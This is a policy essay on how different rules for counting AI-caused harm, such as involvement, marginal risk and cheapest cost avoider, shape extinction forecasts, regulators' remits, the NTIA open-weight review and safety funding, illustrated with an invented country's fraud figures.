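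Organised forecasts need more precise wording. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and subject experts estimated various risks up to 2100. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Vermeer's team at RAND thought that a few thousand people could revive the species, so a disaster that left that many survivors could count as extinction in the tournament but not in RAND's study.

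The tournament had separate questions about extinction caused by AI, by engineered pathogens and by nuclear weapons. An AI-designed virus could count under AI, pathogens or both, depending on how a forecaster interprets "caused by", so two forecasters who expect the same future can give different numbers. The institute avoided this problem in its 2025 survey on epidemic risk by asking about the epidemic itself and not about AI's part in it.

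A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses another rule. Forecasters estimate the chance that, if a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100, it will be mainly due to the deployment of AI systems. "Mainly" is stricter than a but-for test. A virus that terrorists could not have made without AI passes the but-for test, but a judge could reasonably decide that the terrorists or the virus were the main cause.

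In the invented example with a total risk of 9 percent, suppose each catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who counts only the takeover should answer 5/9, or 56 percent. One who also counts the pandemics and nuclear wars that would not happen without AI should answer 6.2/9, or 69 percent. Both numbers are conditional on some catastrophe having happened, so neither is the probability of an AI catastrophe.

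In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster estimated a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median expert estimated 3 percent. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

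Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction. Somebody could expect very capable AI soon and still agree with RAND that killing everyone is hard. But a forecaster who gave a low number because powerful AI seemed decades away no longer has that reason. The experts gave the higher estimate of the risk, 3 percent, and their Olympiad forecast was also closer, but this is only weak evidence for their estimate because that forecast was still about five years too late.

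## How the choice of rule directs regulation and safety work

Governments and funders who read forecasts of catastrophe or totals of AI harm have to decide who should act, and the counting rule often suggests an answer. A harm counted as fraud looks like a job for the police and the banks, while the same harm counted as AI harm looks like a job for an AI regulator or the company that built the model. A few documents show a rule leading to a decision. More often, we know only that officials cited a number when they announced a measure, not whether they would have acted without it.

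### Leaving AI to the agency for each channel

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, treated the calls as illegal robocalls. It ruled in February that a 1991 law on calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice also covers AI-generated voices. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the phone company that transmitted them agreed to pay $1 million.

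The FCC could rule within weeks because it already had a suitable law and did not need to estimate how much difference the clone had made. But that law applies to people who make or carry calls, so neither penalty affected the company whose software had cloned the voice.

FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, describes the wider problem that many institutions deal with a single sector while AI risks cut across sectors. Suppose that in the invented country, AI adds 8 million to losses from hacking and 7 million to the cost of medical errors, besides the 9 million it adds to fraud. The police, the cyber agency and the health ministry each have another problem that costs 10 million, so each reasonably makes AI its second priority. Yet AI costs the country 24 million in total, more than any of the problems ranked above it, and nobody has added up the three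 figures.

We can only infer that this happens to real agencies, because few estimate AI's share of the harm they deal with. Britain tries to guard against it by requiring the owners of risks on its national register to report how AI worsens them.

### Giving the whole harm to an AI regulator

A regulator responsible for all AI harm would add up the figures, and under the involvement rule its total would be too high. In the invented country, it would attribute 30 million in fraud losses to AI. A minister might then approve a restriction on voice cloning that costs 12 million a year, although it could save at most 9 million.

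Officials cite counts of this kind. In November 2025, the British government announced a change in the law to let approved AI developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce sexual images of children. Developers had been wary of such tests because creating the images is a crime. The announcement cited Internet Watch Foundation figures showing that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled in a year, from 199 to 426. We can only infer that the figures influenced the decision, but the count suits the measure because each image came from a model that somebody could have tested.

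Broader counts are less useful for choosing a policy measure. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued for a British system of reporting AI incidents and cited more than 10,000 incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. That total shows there would be plenty to report, but not how many incidents the reports would help to prevent. Lawmakers can also receive a wrong number. The press release for the US Senate bill on training data used a number based on reports of abuse material that were mostly false.

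### Marginal risk and open-weight models

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, documented its use of a counting rule unusually well. In 2023, President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The report, published in July 2024, judged these models by their marginal risk. According to its *Background* chapter, a risk had to meet three conditions to count.

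1. It is greater for models with open weights than for similar closed models.
2. It is greater for these powerful models than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
3. Future open models would add to it, beyond what the open models already released make possible.

The third condition takes into account that developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It also means every release raises the baseline for the next.

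NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter considered two dangers: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automated cyberattacks. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. It adds that if other countries able to develop such models did not restrict them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. The example of the five interchangeable voice cloners raises the same problem for companies.

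NTIA recognised the rule's weaknesses. It warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive too late. The recommendation of restraint therefore depends partly on who has the burden of proof. If the government had required developers to show that a new model added no risk, the same lack of evidence would have counted against release.

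NTIA explains how its rule led to its recommendation, but there is no such documentation for the policy that followed. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and set up a different system in June 2026, in which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models for cybersecurity tests. In early August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models would be exempt. The details emerged after a White House meeting with leading technology companies, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

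The exemption may not have lasted. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the level of the most advanced systems. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what comparison officials had made, if any.

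Since then, the administration has concentrated on Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters story from November, reports that officials were considering making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The aim was to discourage its use without new restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put the developers of these models on its trade blacklist. The disclosure rule would depend on a model's origin, which is not among NTIA's conditions. On NTIA's test, a Chinese model would add no more risk than an identical American one, though officials may have good reasons to distrust it.

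### What safety teams and funders track

Marginal risk also influences what safety teams work on. In April 2025, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which lists five conditions a danger must meet before the company tracks it as a possible source of severe harm. One is that the danger is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the outcome without advanced AI, using only older tools such as those available in 2021. OpenAI kept tracking biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but dropped persuasion, leaving it to its usage policies and other rules.

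We can't attribute that change to the "net new" condition alone, since the other conditions also exclude some dangers. But the condition makes it harder for old harms such as fraud to qualify. A large enough change in scale or cost can count as new, however, so very cheap fraud on a large scale might still qualify.

Funders also divide their work by subject. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has separate programmes for advanced AI and for biosecurity. A project to stop chatbots from helping terrorists make a virus would fit either. The AI team would probably compare it with other work on models, and the biosecurity team with better masks or faster vaccines, so it could look strong to one team and weak to the other. This is an inference from how the programmes are organised, not a documented effect on grants.

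### What 272 experts considered most severe

In a *Delphi study*, researchers ask experts the same questions in several rounds and show them each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025 with 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts mostly rated only the kinds they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one.

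For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this for two scenarios, one with no additional measures against AI risks and one with "pragmatic", cost-effective measures. The table shows the chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

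| Risk | No additional measures, in percent | Pragmatic measures, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 | 7 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 | 11 |
| False information | 12.8 | 5 to 10 |

Without additional measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, all 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance. Not all of these very high estimates are of mass death. If experts added up losses over five years, $100 billion would average $20 billion a year, about the same as the losses from all kinds of crime that victims reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025. Saeri and colleagues caution that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't.

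The 24 categories only partly separate AI's own failures from AI used in other harms. One group covers deliberate misuse, including fraud, disinformation, and weapons and cyberattacks, and another covers failures of AI systems. But the second group includes dangerous capabilities, which can cause harm through misuse or through an AI pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping somebody make a bioweapon could plausibly go in either category. Competition is a risk factor because it leads developers to release unsafe systems, and the resulting harm belongs in other categories.

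Adding the five percentages in the middle column would give 90 percent, which is not the chance of any event. The study did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, or how much of the harm would occur without AI. The category for weapons and cyberattacks covers "using" AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm, which is close to an involvement rule.

The experts gave most of the responsibility for addressing these risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's page, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforced rules. However, the experts gave a single score for who ought to lead the response, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. A regulator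 would need to know whether a high score for developers means that they cause a risk, could prevent it, or both.

### Whether one risk takes attention from another

Ranking risks matters more if attention to one draws attention away from another. In spring 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. Critics replied that such warnings distracted people from harm AI was already doing. A June editorial in Nature argued that talk of AI destroying humanity "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now".

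Later events give this claim little support. Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Two days later, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million, mainly for work on current harms. Google searches for prominent critics of AI's current harms, and for the organisations they work with, stayed about as common or became more common after that spring. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November were about extreme dangers. The organisers explained that other national and international processes were already dealing with harms such as bias.

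These facts leave room for doubt because every kind of interest in AI was growing quickly after the release of ChatGPT. Attention to bias might have grown even more without the warnings about extinction, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi avoided this problem in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) by randomly assigning people to read different headlines about AI in survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

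This is good evidence about public opinion, but it is harder for a small agency to work on two problems at once than for a reader to worry about both. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's work, although ministers justified the change by citing national security and crime, not extinction.

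Whether work on AI fraud competes with work on loss of control depends partly on how each is funded. If a government counts both as AI harm and gives them a single budget, they compete directly. If the police investigate fraud and an AI institute studies loss of control, each with its own budget, more work on one doesn't have to reduce the other.

### Following prevention instead of cause

Some of these disputes may be unnecessary. A government can ask which measures would prevent the most harm for their cost, instead of asking how much harm AI caused. FAS takes roughly this approach, sorting its recommendations by whether they reduce the threat, people's vulnerability to it or its consequences.

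Health researchers distinguish *attributable* harm, which past exposure to a risk has caused, from *avoidable* harm, which people could still prevent by changing exposure now (Murray and Lopez, 1999). If every smoker quit today, some would still develop lung cancer from the cigarettes they had already smoked, so the avoidable harm is smaller than the attributable harm. The same can be true of AI. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If criminals have already downloaded a voice cloner, banning it now will prevent only some of the harm it causes.

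A safeguard can also prevent more harm than AI caused. In the invented country, AI added 9 million to fraud losses. But if banks held large payments to new recipients for a day, they might prevent 40 million in losses, mostly from frauds in which AI made no difference.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a way to choose between such measures in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge the cost of accidents to the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost, even if most people would blame someone else. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents would.

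Suppose companies that sell voice-cloning tools could check that the person being cloned had agreed, but some fraudsters would get around the check by using downloaded software. Amounts are in millions.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented if it is the only measure | Loss prevented if the other is already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning companies check for consent | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Banks hold large first payments for a day | 8 | 40 | 38.8 |

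The last column assumes that the payment hold prevents 40 percent of each kind of fraud. The banks would spend 0.20 for every 1 of losses prevented and the cloning companies 0.33, so both measures are worth taking. If the law makes only the banks pay for losses, the cloning companies have no financial reason to spend 1 million on a check that would save 1.8 million.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

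Banks are a strong candidate for anti-fraud regulation because the money has to pass through them, whatever technology the criminal used. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, and nobody has to establish whether a caller's voice was cloned.

A platform may be better placed than a bank to prevent fraud that starts with an advertisement, because it can remove the advertisement before thousands of people see it. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed that a platform should compensate banks for refunds if it knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The platform would therefore pay only when it had the information to act at little expense.

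A supplier of synthetic DNA can check orders to guard against engineered viruses, whether customers learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook. But suppliers need help to keep up with AI. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most of them, but not all.

Intervening at the developer makes more sense if one change to a model prevents harm through several channels at once, or if nobody can intervene later. Saeri and colleagues note that the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards in the model could reduce all three. A company that runs a closed model can also ban a hacker's account, which is cheaper than improving security at every hospital the hacker might attack. The developer of an open-weight model has its best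 opportunity to prevent harm before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* therefore argues that reviews must be backed by a ban on models that fail them, though it acknowledges that many people think such a ban is unenforceable.

This approach still requires causal estimates, which it was supposed to avoid, but they are easier to make. To know that a payment hold prevents 40 million in losses, somebody has to compare losses with and without the hold. A bank can do this by holding payments for a random half of its customers and counting the frauds in each half, whereas nobody can remove AI from half a country. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff also proposed in 1972 that a court should only decide who was in the best position to weigh the costs and act on the answer, and leave the rest to that party.

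This helps with frequent harms such as fraud, but no trial can show which safeguard would have prevented a rare catastrophe. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage also has too little reason to prevent it. Regulators would then have to require precautions in advance and choose them using estimates as uncertain as any in the forecasts of extinction.

### Who benefits from each rule

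Developers of open models have an interest in the marginal-risk rule, because a new model rarely adds much to what is already available. Meta, Microsoft and Databricks were among those that recommended this approach or argued in its terms when NTIA asked for comments. Civil-society groups such as Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology did too, which suggests that the rule also appeals to people for other reasons. In an industry letter from August 2026, Microsoft (2026) accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibiting them. Closed developers could gain from restrictions on open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States.

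Under the final-channel rule, an agency responsible for fraud or disease keeps its remit and comparable statistics. Under the involvement rule, a new AI regulator can justify a larger budget, though this is inferred from its incentives. Security vendors also gain when AI seems to be behind most attacks, and some of the people who wrote the withdrawn ransomware paper worked for one. Campaigners can get more attention with a large total, while people who worry mainly about AI takeover have reason to want AI listed as a separate risk.

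UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, classifies frauds by where they began. It found that about 70 percent of the 2024 cases in which victims were tricked into sending money started online, and it uses such figures to argue that technology companies should share the cost of refunds. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study, in which experts assigned primary responsibility to developers and governments. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank only reviewed the study's design and did not influence the results.

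A rule can be right even if its supporters benefit from it, so it is more useful to check whether they also apply it when it works against them. NTIA's conditions, for example, cover marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. A company that excludes harm that would have happened anyway should also exclude benefits people would have had anyway. In the invented country, the seller of the banks' detection systems might claim to have prevented 10 million in losses. If bank staff would have stopped 4 million of that without AI, the seller can claim only 6 million under the same rule.
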